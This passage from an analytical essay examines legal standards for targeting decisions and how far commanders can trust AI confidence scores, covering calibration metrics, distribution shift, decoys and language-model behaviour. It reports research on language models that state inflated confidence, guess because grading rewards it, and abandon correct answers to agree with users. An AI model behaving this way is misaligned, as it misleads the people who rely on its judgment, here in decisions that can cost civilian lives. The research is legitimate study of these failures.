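Under the new text, an officer who knows nothing about a vehicle must now leave it alone. The text helps less when the evidence is weak, because it doesn't specify how strongly the information must "indicate" a military objective. A soldier whose tablet shows a 59 per cent chance that three approaching men are hostile could claim to have such an indication. The department could also drop the presumption in a later edition of the manual without any change in a treaty.

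### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, and training and doctrine for each system. When the department published the directive, it added that people who authorise or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care.

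None of this sets a level of certainty. An officer can exercise judgment over a recommendation whether it is 59 or 99 per cent likely to be right. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither the 2023 directive nor its predecessor makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. American officials have defended the vagueness by arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The point is fair, since missile defence and infantry patrols differ a great deal, but it leaves the officer at the road junction with no guidance about his own case. Allies use similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's.

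The Department of Defense's directive may not cover the software on the officer's screen. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to an operator. The same yellow outline could therefore fall under the directive when the software is part of a missile launcher, but not when it is a separate intelligence program. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Article 36 of the Protocol raises a similar question. It requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, and a program that only recommends is not obviously any of these.

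The directive's 2023 wording may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. Congress may also write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. The act was still a bill on 17 November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

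### Should the legal standard have a number?

Scholars disagree about how precisely "reasonable" can be defined, but the minimum Haque sets for any attack seems easy to translate into a probability. A belief that a man is a combatant hardly seems reasonable if the evidence makes it more likely that he is a civilian, so the minimum would be at least 50 per cent.

Schmitt and Schauss resist setting fixed levels of certainty. They ask how certain a reasonable attacker would want to be in the same or similar circumstances, so a court has no percentage to apply.

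The argument for a numerical threshold is that officers can use the same words to mean very different levels of certainty. One may feel reasonably certain at 65 per cent and another only at 95, and neither will find out unless somebody asks. Whoever configures the software has to choose a number anyway, possibly without consulting a lawyer.

One argument against setting a number is that a probability can be high for the wrong sort of reason. Suppose four out of five men who use a certain track at night are fighters. Any man on the track then has an 80 per cent chance of being a fighter before anyone has looked at him. Another man, on a different road, has an 80 per cent chance because an observer thinks he saw him carrying a mortar tube. Many people would find it much worse to shoot the first man, since nothing he has done distinguishes him from the civilians on the track. Courts face the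 same problem with purely statistical evidence, and are often reluctant to convict on it even when the probability of guilt is high. An opaque model makes the two cases hard to tell apart, because it may show only "80 per cent" for both men.

This objection doesn't apply to using a number as a minimum. A headquarters can forbid any attack below, say, 90 per cent and still require its officers to have evidence about the particular target. The danger is that an officer who sees 91 per cent will treat it as permission to attack and stop asking questions.

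### Where the law and the arithmetic part

The law doesn't allow a commander to attack someone who is probably harmless, even when the stakes are high enough to bring the action threshold down to a level that would justify it, as with the suspected bomber. In the road example, a detector flags 18 hostile vehicles and 49 civilian ones. If each vehicle holds one person, and each hostile driver would go on to kill ten people, then destroying all 67 vehicles would kill 49 civilians and prevent 180 deaths. Each flagged vehicle has a 27 per cent chance of being hostile, which is above the threshold of 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so on this arithmetic the commander should destroy them all.

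In law the commander needs a reasonable belief about each target, and a 27 per cent chance can't support one. The lives at stake don't change this. An earlier ICTY judgment had described attacks on civilians as criminal "when not justified by military necessity". The judges in Galić's case rejected that wording, because the article contains no exceptions. (Soldiers may also fire in self-defence under national rules, but those rules generally require a reasonable belief that there is a threat.)

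The duty to verify can also be stricter than a comparison of expected losses. In the example of the vehicle among the houses, an officer who is 99.2 per cent sure has an expected loss of 0.152 from firing at once (19 × 0.008) and 0.2 from sending the drone round again, so the comparison favours firing. Article 57 requires all feasible checks, even those that increase the expected loss. How far the two conflict depends on what the 0.2 represents. If it is the risk that a launcher will escape and fire, that is a military consideration, and an officer could argue that the check wasn't feasible. That argument is much weaker if the 0.2 is only flying time.

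The law sometimes allows a commander to fire with less certainty than his own weighing of the harms requires. A belief that is 90 per cent likely to be right may well be reasonable in law, even if by his own weighing he needs 95 per cent. A commander who treated the legal minimum as a target would fire in cases where he himself thinks firing would do more expected harm than holding fire. For a ship facing a doubtful radar track that can't be a civilian aircraft, the rules on doubt protect nobody it might hit, and the ship may fire on a belief that is only 10 per cent likely to be right.

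### What a confidence score counts for

Under the Protocol, a confidence score has the same status as any other information available to the commander, such as an informant's report or a blurred photograph. Its weight depends on what the commander knows or should know about it. An officer who knows that most flagged vehicles on a road are civilian can't reasonably believe that one is military because of the flag alone, even if the screen shows 90 per cent confidence.

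If nobody has told the officer this, their belief may be reasonable and the fault may lie higher up. Article 57 also applies to those who plan attacks. A headquarters that fields a detector without asking how often it is wrong has arguably not done everything feasible, even if every officer who uses it behaves sensibly.

People who take a permissive view of AI in targeting say commanders have always relied on sources they could not question. A commander can't cross-examine an agent behind enemy lines, and few could explain how a radar separates an aircraft from a flock of birds. The law requires the commander to have a reasonable belief, but not to understand how every source behind it works. Israel's armed forces say their systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each proposed target independently. Lawyers who defend the Israeli practice add that intelligence officers, engineers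 and legal advisers review the proposals before a commander decides. These lawyers think it is a good start for the commander to know what data the system uses, how it weighs them and where it is weak.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the reported Israeli use of these systems since October 2023 and argue that they are not harmless aids. The systems help to identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. They also argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias distort the oversight meant to catch mistakes.

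Their argument bears on the presumption of civilian status. An officer who reviews a list of nominated people sees them as suspects from the start, and may look for a reason to remove someone even though the law requires a reason to include each person.

Both camps accept that a human must form a reasonable belief, and they disagree mainly about how the review works in practice. The permissive argument is sound only if the reviewers bring evidence of their own rather than rereading the system's output. The comparison with a human agent is also weaker than it looks, because an intelligence officer can often ask the agent's handler how the agent came to know something. A commander can't get a useful answer to that question about an opaque model and has to depend on the model's past record.

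The commander can't check the model's reasoning, so verification has to concentrate on the target. The officer at the road junction could look at the image without the box, find out how old it is, and ask for a sensor that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Which of these steps are feasible depends heavily on time. An analyst with 72 seconds for each recommendation can't do much, and might truthfully say that nothing more was feasible. But a command that set that pace can't easily use it as an excuse unless the enemy forced it to, for instance by launching a salvo of missiles.

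An opaque system also makes it harder to investigate a strike that goes wrong. Because the law judges commanders on what they could have known at the time, an investigator needs to see what the screen showed, which version of the model produced it and what other reports the commander had. If the command didn't keep those records, a careful commander may be unable to prove that his belief was reasonable, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove the case against a reckless one.

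## Can the AI's stated confidence be believed?

A commander can believe a confidence score only if someone has compared the system's earlier scores with what the targets turned out to be, in conditions like the present ones. Without that comparison, nobody knows how a score of 90 per cent relates to the actual probability that a vehicle is hostile.

The property to look for is calibration. A system is calibrated if 90 per cent of the claims it makes at 90 per cent are true, and likewise for every other score it gives. In symbols,

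P(right | score = s) = s, for every score s.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. On days when the forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it has to rain about 30 per cent of the time. It isn't enough for the forecaster's average prediction to match the overall share of rainy days.

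A single outcome can't show whether a score was right. The War on the Rocks article about the soldier's tablet uses the example of the 2016 US election, when forecasters gave Hillary Clinton perhaps a 70 per cent chance. Many people took her defeat as proof that the forecasts had failed, but something with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten. In the same way, one strike at 95 per cent confidence, whether right or wrong, isn't enough to judge a system.

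### Measuring calibration

Suppose a unit has checked 200 of its system's recommendations against what the vehicles turned out to be. In this example, the system gives only three scores, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 7 points |

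A reliability diagram plots stated confidence along the bottom and the share of correct calls up the side. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point lies on it, but the points at 80 and 95 per cent fall below it, which means the system is overconfident at those levels.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations at each score. For this table it is (50 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 100 × 7)/200, which is 6 points, or 0.06. Real systems give scores such as 83.4 per cent, so an analyst first has to group them into bands. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result is sensitive to the choice of bands. ECE also ignores the direction of the gap, so it doesn't distinguish an overconfident system from an underconfident one.

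The Brier score needs no bands. Count each recommendation as y = 1 if it was right and y = 0 if it was wrong, and average the squared differences from the stated probability:

Brier score = average of (s − y)².

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a system's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the call was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right call at 95 per cent contributes 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025. The average over all 200 recommendations is 0.170, compared with 0.25 for a system that always answers 50 per cent. A system can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If its calls are right 88 per cent of the time, stating 88 per cent gives an expected score of 0.106, while stating 95 per cent gives 0.111.

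### Errors near the threshold matter most

For the vehicle among the houses, W is 19 and M is 1, so the action threshold is 95 per cent. If claims made at 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time, firing and holding fire have the same expected loss, 0.95. In the unit's record, such claims were right only 88 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 2.28 (0.12 × 19) for firing and 0.88 for holding fire. Firing on all 100 of those claims would result in a total loss of 228, compared with 88 for ignoring them all.

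The gap at 80 per cent is larger but does no harm here, because the officer should hold fire whether the true figure is 80 or 70. For the incoming missile, with its threshold of 10 per cent, none of the gaps in the table would change the decision. ECE includes all these gaps even when they don't affect the decision, so a command choosing between two systems should compare their records near the thresholds it will use.

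Those may be very high. If a drone can settle the matter for a loss of 0.2, firing at once makes sense only above about 98.9 per cent. A system that claims 99.5 per cent and is right 97 per cent of the time seems nearly perfect, but firing on its word has an expected loss of 0.57, almost three times the loss from checking. (Telling 97 from 99.5 per cent takes a large test, because errors are rare in both cases.)

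### Why calibration isn't enough

Of the unit's 200 recommendations, 153 were right, or 76.5 per cent. A system that gave each recommendation a score of 76.5 per cent would have an ECE of zero on this record, but it would be useless for choosing between vehicles, since all would have the same score. Its Brier score would be 0.180, slightly worse than the 0.170 of the overconfident system, which generally gives its right calls higher scores than its wrong ones.

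That ability is called discrimination. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right call has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The overconfident system has an AUROC of 0.68 and the constant one 0.5.

A confidence score can also be calibrated overall but inaccurate in particular settings. Suppose a system gives 1,000 vehicles a score of 95 per cent, and 950 of them are hostile, so the score is calibrated overall. Of the 800 vehicles in open country, 792 are hostile, which is 99 per cent. Of the 200 in cities, 158 are hostile, which is 79 per cent. Cities therefore account for 42 of the 50 errors, and a wrong strike is most likely to kill bystanders there.

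With W at 19 and M at 1 everywhere, firing at all 1,000 vehicles and holding fire on all of them each lead to a total loss of 950. An officer who fires in open country and holds fire in cities reduces the loss to 310 (8 × 19 + 158). Every vehicle has the same score, so the whole improvement comes from knowing where the score is less reliable.

A command can ask for separate records by terrain, sensor and type of target. But each split leaves fewer cases in each record, and the testers have to think of the right split first. If the system goes wrong mainly on vehicles towing farm machinery, and nobody has sorted the record that way, a good average will hide the problem.

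### When conditions change

Even a good record applies only to the conditions under which it was collected. A difference between those conditions and the conditions of use is called distribution shift.

A change in the base rate alone can make a confidence score wrong. If the supplier tests the detector described earlier where half the vehicles are hostile, a label of "95 per cent" is well calibrated. On the road with few hostile vehicles, the detector still reports 95 per cent, but only 27 per cent of its flags are right. Someone who knows the new base rate can correct the figure, provided the detector still flags the same shares of hostile and civilian vehicles. Snow, a new camera or an unfamiliar type of lorry could change those shares by an amount nobody has measured.

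An AI's confidence score may not fall when the object is unlike anything in its training data. A classifier typically computes a raw score for each label it has learned and converts these into percentages that add up to 100. The percentages depend only on the differences between the raw scores. With two labels, a lead of 3 for "launcher" over "bus" produces 95 per cent, whether the vehicle closely resembles a launcher or resembles neither. A drilling rig that looks little like a launcher, and even less like a bus, could therefore be labelled a launcher with 95 per cent confidence. Developers can add a label for "something else", but the model will learn it only from the examples they happened to collect.

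Oktenli, in *Military AI*, describes an operator who sees a recommendation with a confidence of 87 per cent. He argues that the figure is informative within the range of situations used to validate the system but means almost nothing for a case unlike any of them, and that it looks the same on the screen either way. He wants every score to state the validated range and whether the present case falls inside it. His article is commentary and offers no data, but the detector's drop from 95 to 27 per cent is an example of what he fears. His remedy requires software that can recognise an unfamiliar case, which will be hardest when an enemy has deliberately made the case look familiar.

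Suppose a system flags 100 vehicles as launchers, each with 95 per cent confidence, and 95 of them are launchers. The enemy then sets out 95 inflatable launchers, and the system flags them all with the same confidence. Only 95 of the 195 flags are now right, or 49 per cent, but the screen still displays 95 per cent for each. A wrong strike on a decoy in an empty field wastes a munition and kills nobody, so W is smaller than for an occupied vehicle, but the enemy can also put a decoy next to a school, where a strike could kill civilians.

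An enemy can also disguise a military target as a civilian one. A launcher hidden under the bodywork of a bus may get a high score for "civilian". Researchers have also found that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong label with high confidence. Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt to the model and will keep using a trick that works. Even a long record from before the trick won't help a commander judge whether the model's confidence is justified against it.

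### Correcting the score

If a system is consistently overconfident, engineers can adjust its confidence scores without retraining it. They test it on cases with known answers that were kept out of the training data, and choose the adjustment that makes its scores match how often it is right. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a single constant.

For the unit's system, a constant of 1.48 works well. A score of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Dividing by 1.48 gives 1.99, which converts back to 88 per cent. The same constant turns 80 per cent into 72 and 60 per cent into 57, close to the 70 and 60 per cent in the record. With two labels, the correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination. It also can't separate the cities from the open country in the other example, because it changes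 equal scores by the same amount.

Recalibration works only if scores relate to results in use as they did in the held-out cases. A correction worked out in summer may be wrong in winter, or when the base rate changes.

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a corrected percentage, with a guarantee that the set will contain the true label in, say, at least 95 per cent of cases. To achieve this, a developer could take 99 held-out vehicles, record the score that the model gave to the true label of each, and use the fifth-lowest score as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 20 per cent, the set for a new vehicle contains every label with a score of at least 20 per cent. A vehicle scored as 90 per cent hostile and 10 per cent civilian gets only the label "hostile". One scored at 70 and 30 gets both labels, which means the system can't determine which is right.

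The method relies on an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the new vehicle in with the 100, it could be any one of them. The score of its true label is then equally likely to take any place in the order, so it falls below the cut-off at most five times in 100. This holds even if the model is poor, although the sets then include both labels more often. The assumption fails if the enemy changes tactics after the test.

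The 95 per cent is also easy to misread because it covers all the sets, including those with both labels, which can't be wrong. If 40 sets in 100 contain both labels and five sets are wrong, all five errors fall among the other 60. A set that contains only "hostile" or only "civilian" is then right about 92 per cent of the time, which is too low for the vehicle among the houses. The guarantee also averages over terrain, so it may hold overall but fail in cities.

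### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

Staffs may soon take advice from language models on much more than labelling vehicles. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026) lists planning tasks a model could help with, including generating courses of action, simulating the enemy's moves and comparing plans. An officer can ask such a model how sure it is, but the confidence it states may have little to do with its accuracy.

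A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the question is whether a vehicle is (A) hostile or (B) civilian, an engineer can read off the probability of "A". An officer using a chat window instead asks for a percentage, and the model generates "90 per cent" the way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people talk when they feel sure, not how often those people are right. Commercial services often withhold the token probabilities, so the percentage in words may be all the officer can get. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret for a written plan, because the same plan can be worded in many ways and the probability is spread across all of them.

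The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, tends to calibrate the token probabilities. The model is penalised for putting probability on the wrong continuations, so if it gave 95 per cent to continuations that occur 88 per cent of the time, lowering the figure would reduce the penalty. In OpenAI's 2023 results for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after this stage and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

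In much of that later training, raters compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward for a confident answer than for "I don't know."

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that, after preference training, the confidence a model states in words can be better calibrated than its token probabilities, though still too high when a user simply asks for it. The same paper reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. This matters because engineers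 can often repair poor calibration, but they can recover almost no information from a score that is nearly always at its maximum.

A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. The researchers reduced calibration error considerably by reading that signal and steering the stated confidence to match it. An armed force could do the same only with access to the model's internals, which a user of a commercial service doesn't have.

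### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, blame much of the overconfidence on how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses.

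"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, answering is the better choice only when the probability of being right is above t. At t = 95 per cent the deduction is 19 points, so the rule matches the action threshold with W at 19 and M at 1. A command could grade a candidate system this way, using deductions that reflect its own estimate of the harm a wrong answer would do. The proposal shows how to remove an incentive to guess, but it doesn't establish how much of today's overconfidence that incentive caused.

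Some errors begin earlier, in the first stage of training. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only that stage to invent at least 20 per cent of the birthdays it gives. The name of an enemy battalion's deputy commander is probably a similar fact. Letting the model search a database can help, but if the search finds nothing, the usual grading still favours a guess.

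### Measurements on recent models

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2022 found larger language models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Test results for later models are more mixed and depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence but were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close. The researchers checked those stated chances against official life tables. The models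 stated an average chance of 34 per cent that their guess was within a year, when the true chance was under 10 per cent.

People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. If military questions behave similarly, confidence scores will be most inflated on the difficult cases where a commander most wants help. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated than chat models on the life-expectancy task, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

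ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question had four options, so a system that guesses and honestly reports 25 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among Google's newer releases, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better-calibrated one. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the leaders' advantage came from knowing more answers.

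Forecasting success at a long and uncertain task seems to be much harder. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to state the chance for each. Its average forecast on the 87 valid problems was 62 per cent, but it solved only nine (10 per cent). The expected calibration error was 0.513. It solved only three of the eight problems with forecasts between 80 and 89 per cent.

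Part of that gap may come from selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick those it overrates. Its ranking still had some value, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75 per cent or more, and 5 of the other 70. A staff could use scores like these to decide which plan to study first, but not as the probability that a plan will work.

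None of these tests used military material. Choosing a course of action is like the mathematical task in that the adviser must forecast the result of a long effort, but in war an enemy is also trying to make the plan fail. There is little reason to expect the AI's confidence to be better calibrated for military decisions.

### An adviser that agrees with the commander

Unlike an image classifier, a language model often receives information about what the commander thinks, and it may shift its answer towards that opinion. This tendency is called sycophancy.

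A user can make a model change its answer without offering any argument. In earlier research cited by *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), just asking "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer under pressure, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it drops a wrong one. A high rate of change therefore doesn't show how often the pressure did harm, but it does mean that an officer can't test an answer just by questioning it.

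*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) isolates the harmful kind of agreement by using only questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are reordered. In all three models tested, a user's wrong opinion overturned more of these answers over several rounds of conversation than after one, and staff discussions usually take several rounds.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that, on philosophical questions with two options, Qwen 3 32B sided with the user's stated opinion 84 per cent of the time and Gemma 2 27B just under 60 per cent. A model that ignored the user would agree about half the time, so Gemma's tendency to agree was fairly mild. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it compared gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

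Sycophancy makes an AI assistant's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a commander thinks a vehicle is 70 per cent likely to be hostile, and the assistant correctly identifies 80 per cent of hostile vehicles and 80 per cent of harmless ones. If it judges independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 (0.8/0.2) and raises the probability to 90 per cent. Suppose instead that half the time it repeats what the commander has said. It will then agree in 90 per cent of cases if the vehicle is hostile and in 60 per cent if it is harmless, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 78 per cent.

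Disagreement from the sycophantic assistant is still as informative as disagreement from an independent adviser. The assistant disagrees in 10 per cent of cases if the vehicle is hostile and 40 per cent if it is harmless, so its disagreement divides the odds that the vehicle is hostile by 4 and lowers the probability to 37 per cent. A commander should therefore take an objection from such an assistant seriously and discount its support.

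The commander can also ask the AI before giving an opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that phrasing something as a question rather than an assertion substantially changes how sycophantic a model appears. This may not be enough in a headquarters, since a draft order or an earlier estimate in the same conversation can reveal what the commander favours.

### What developers ask of their models

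Developers publish rules that address both problems. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), in its October version, asks models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, to make uncertainty clear when needed and to be a "firm sounding board" that will disagree with the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models demands high standards of honesty, and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the qualities the constitution asks for.

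These documents describe what the developers want. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's rules a "north star" and present tests of how closely its models follow them. Anthropic reports that sycophancy and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) are "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this is its own assessment. It also found slightly more responses that were too discouraging, which would make the model's objections less informative.

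A company that builds a product on top of a model can also change the model's behaviour. The October 2025 Model Spec lets explicit instructions from whoever configures the product override the default against misleading users. A command that buys an assistant through a contractor therefore needs to see the contractor's instructions to the model, and to test the finished product rather than rely on the developer's rules.

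## What can justify relying on a model nobody can inspect?

A commander who can't follow a model's reasoning or trust its stated confidence can still ask how often it has been right. On one view, a good enough record is sufficient to justify relying on the model, even if nobody understands how it works.

### The argument from track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium steadies a patient's mood. Patients take both drugs because they work. Relying on a theory has sometimes had worse results. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they thought taking out more tissue would stop the cancer coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

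The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a general form of this argument for computer simulations whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing the output if the process behind it usually gives right answers. Evidence of that can come from tests against known results, the method's past successes and failures, or experts in the field. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the idea to medical AI and add that a trustworthy result isn't enough by itself to justify a doctor acting on it. In the threshold formula, a model's record can help to estimate p, but not W or M.

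Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines an opaque targeting system that has worked as intended in every one of a great many test conditions. He thinks it would be reasonable to call such a system capable and reliable, and even ethical if it also held back whenever the target was unclear or many bystanders might die. Commanders already trust people on this basis, since nobody can see into an intelligence officer's mind either. Wood and colleagues also cite Fritz (2024), *Deference to opaque systems and morally exemplary decisions*, as a general defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions.

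The argument for relying on an opaque model is strongest when it compares the model with whatever the command would use instead. Suppose human analysts are wrong about 8 of every 100 vehicles they nominate, and the model is wrong about 3. A command that insists on the analysts because they can explain themselves accepts five more wrong nominations per 100, and it needs to show why those explanations justify the added risk to the people in those five vehicles.

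Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, denies that people and AI systems are equally opaque. One difference is that the reasons people give can regulate what they do next. An officer who says she calls a vehicle a launcher only when she can see a launch rail has told her colleagues what to hold her to, and she will probably try to stick to it. This gives them some guide to her behaviour in cases that her record doesn't cover, though it doesn't show that her calls are more accurate than the model's.

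Filler (2026) takes a harder line in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, holding that nobody may ethically or legally use a system they can't reliably understand in the setting where they mean to use it. He objects that such systems may be too unpredictable, and he bases this objection on the commander's duty to foresee the effects of an attack. A long record can help a commander foresee those effects, so the rule may not exclude every opaque model, however good, as it would if "understand" meant following the system's reasons. On this reading, Filler and Wood mostly disagree about how well a record predicts the next case.

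A model's track record also covers only the task it was measured on. In one medical study, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the other models tested, but rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used this accurate prediction to decide who could go home would have sent away patients who needed that care, and some would have died. A military model could go wrong in the same way. If patrols have deterred attacks on a road, a model trained on past attacks will rate the road as safe. That rating will stay accurate only until a commander relies on it and moves the patrols elsewhere.

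### How many trials it takes

If a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. To show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs an error-free run long enough that a model with a 1 per cent error rate would rarely complete it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, such a model may pass no more than one time in twenty, so 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05. This requires 299 trials without an error. The number of trials needed to rule out an error rate of e is approximately 3/e.

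| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A shorter test proves less than people might expect. A hundred correct calls out of a hundred rule out only error rates of about 3 per cent or more. A model that errs 1 per cent of the time would get all hundred right in 37 per cent of such tests.

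If enough models take the test, at least one is also likely to pass by luck. If twenty suppliers each submit a model with a 1 per cent error rate, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one model gets through all 299 trials without an error. A command that buys whichever model passes would then overestimate its reliability. A single supplier that keeps adjusting and resubmitting its model similarly gets repeated chances to pass by luck.

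At the 95 per cent threshold for the vehicle among the houses, 59 correct "hostile" flags in a row would be enough. If a drone can check first, the threshold rises to about 98.9 per cent and the number of flags to about 285. The flagged vehicles must resemble those on the actual road, in the same proportions. On the road where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are hostile, even a perfect detector would have to examine about 14,000 vehicles to produce 285 flags.

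Testers can avoid part of this problem by measuring the two kinds of error separately, then using the base rate to calculate precision. For 95 per cent of its flags on that road to be correct, a detector that finds 90 per cent of hostile vehicles must wrongly flag fewer than about one in 1,000 civilian vehicles. To show that it meets this limit, testers would need to run it on about 3,100 civilian vehicles without a single false flag. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, so it would probably fail within the first few dozen.

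All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one flight over the same ten lorries give little more evidence than ten trials. The trials must also resemble use, because a model's performance can change when conditions differ from those in the test, a problem known as distribution shift. If one case in ten comes from conditions that the test left out, and the model gets half of those wrong, it will err at least 5 per cent of the time however well it did in the test.

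### Why war makes a record hard to get

Some kinds of target are common enough to provide the trials needed. At 340 strikes a day, the rate of the Iran campaign, a force could accumulate more than 299 trials within a day if it could find out how each strike turned out. Other cases are rare, and these often have the highest stakes. A missile aimed at a city, or a launcher disguised as an ambulance, might come up a dozen times in a whole war. Twelve correct calls out of twelve are still compatible with an error rate of 22 per cent. Simulation can provide thousands more cases, but simulated disguised launchers may differ from real ones.

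An enemy who adapts also weakens the comparison with drugs. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but nobody designs them to defeat it. Once an enemy finds a disguise that works, there will be fewer of the easy cases that made up the model's record.

Most outcomes are never confirmed, which may be the worst problem. Suppose a command discovers only one in five of its wrong strikes. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will then appear to be wrong 1 per cent of the time. To show that its real error rate is below 1 per cent, the command would need about 1,500 strikes with no known error instead of 299. Journalists found that coalition strikes in Iraq had killed civilians 31 times as often as the coalition had counted. If the command undercounted its errors that badly, it would need more than 9,000 strikes.

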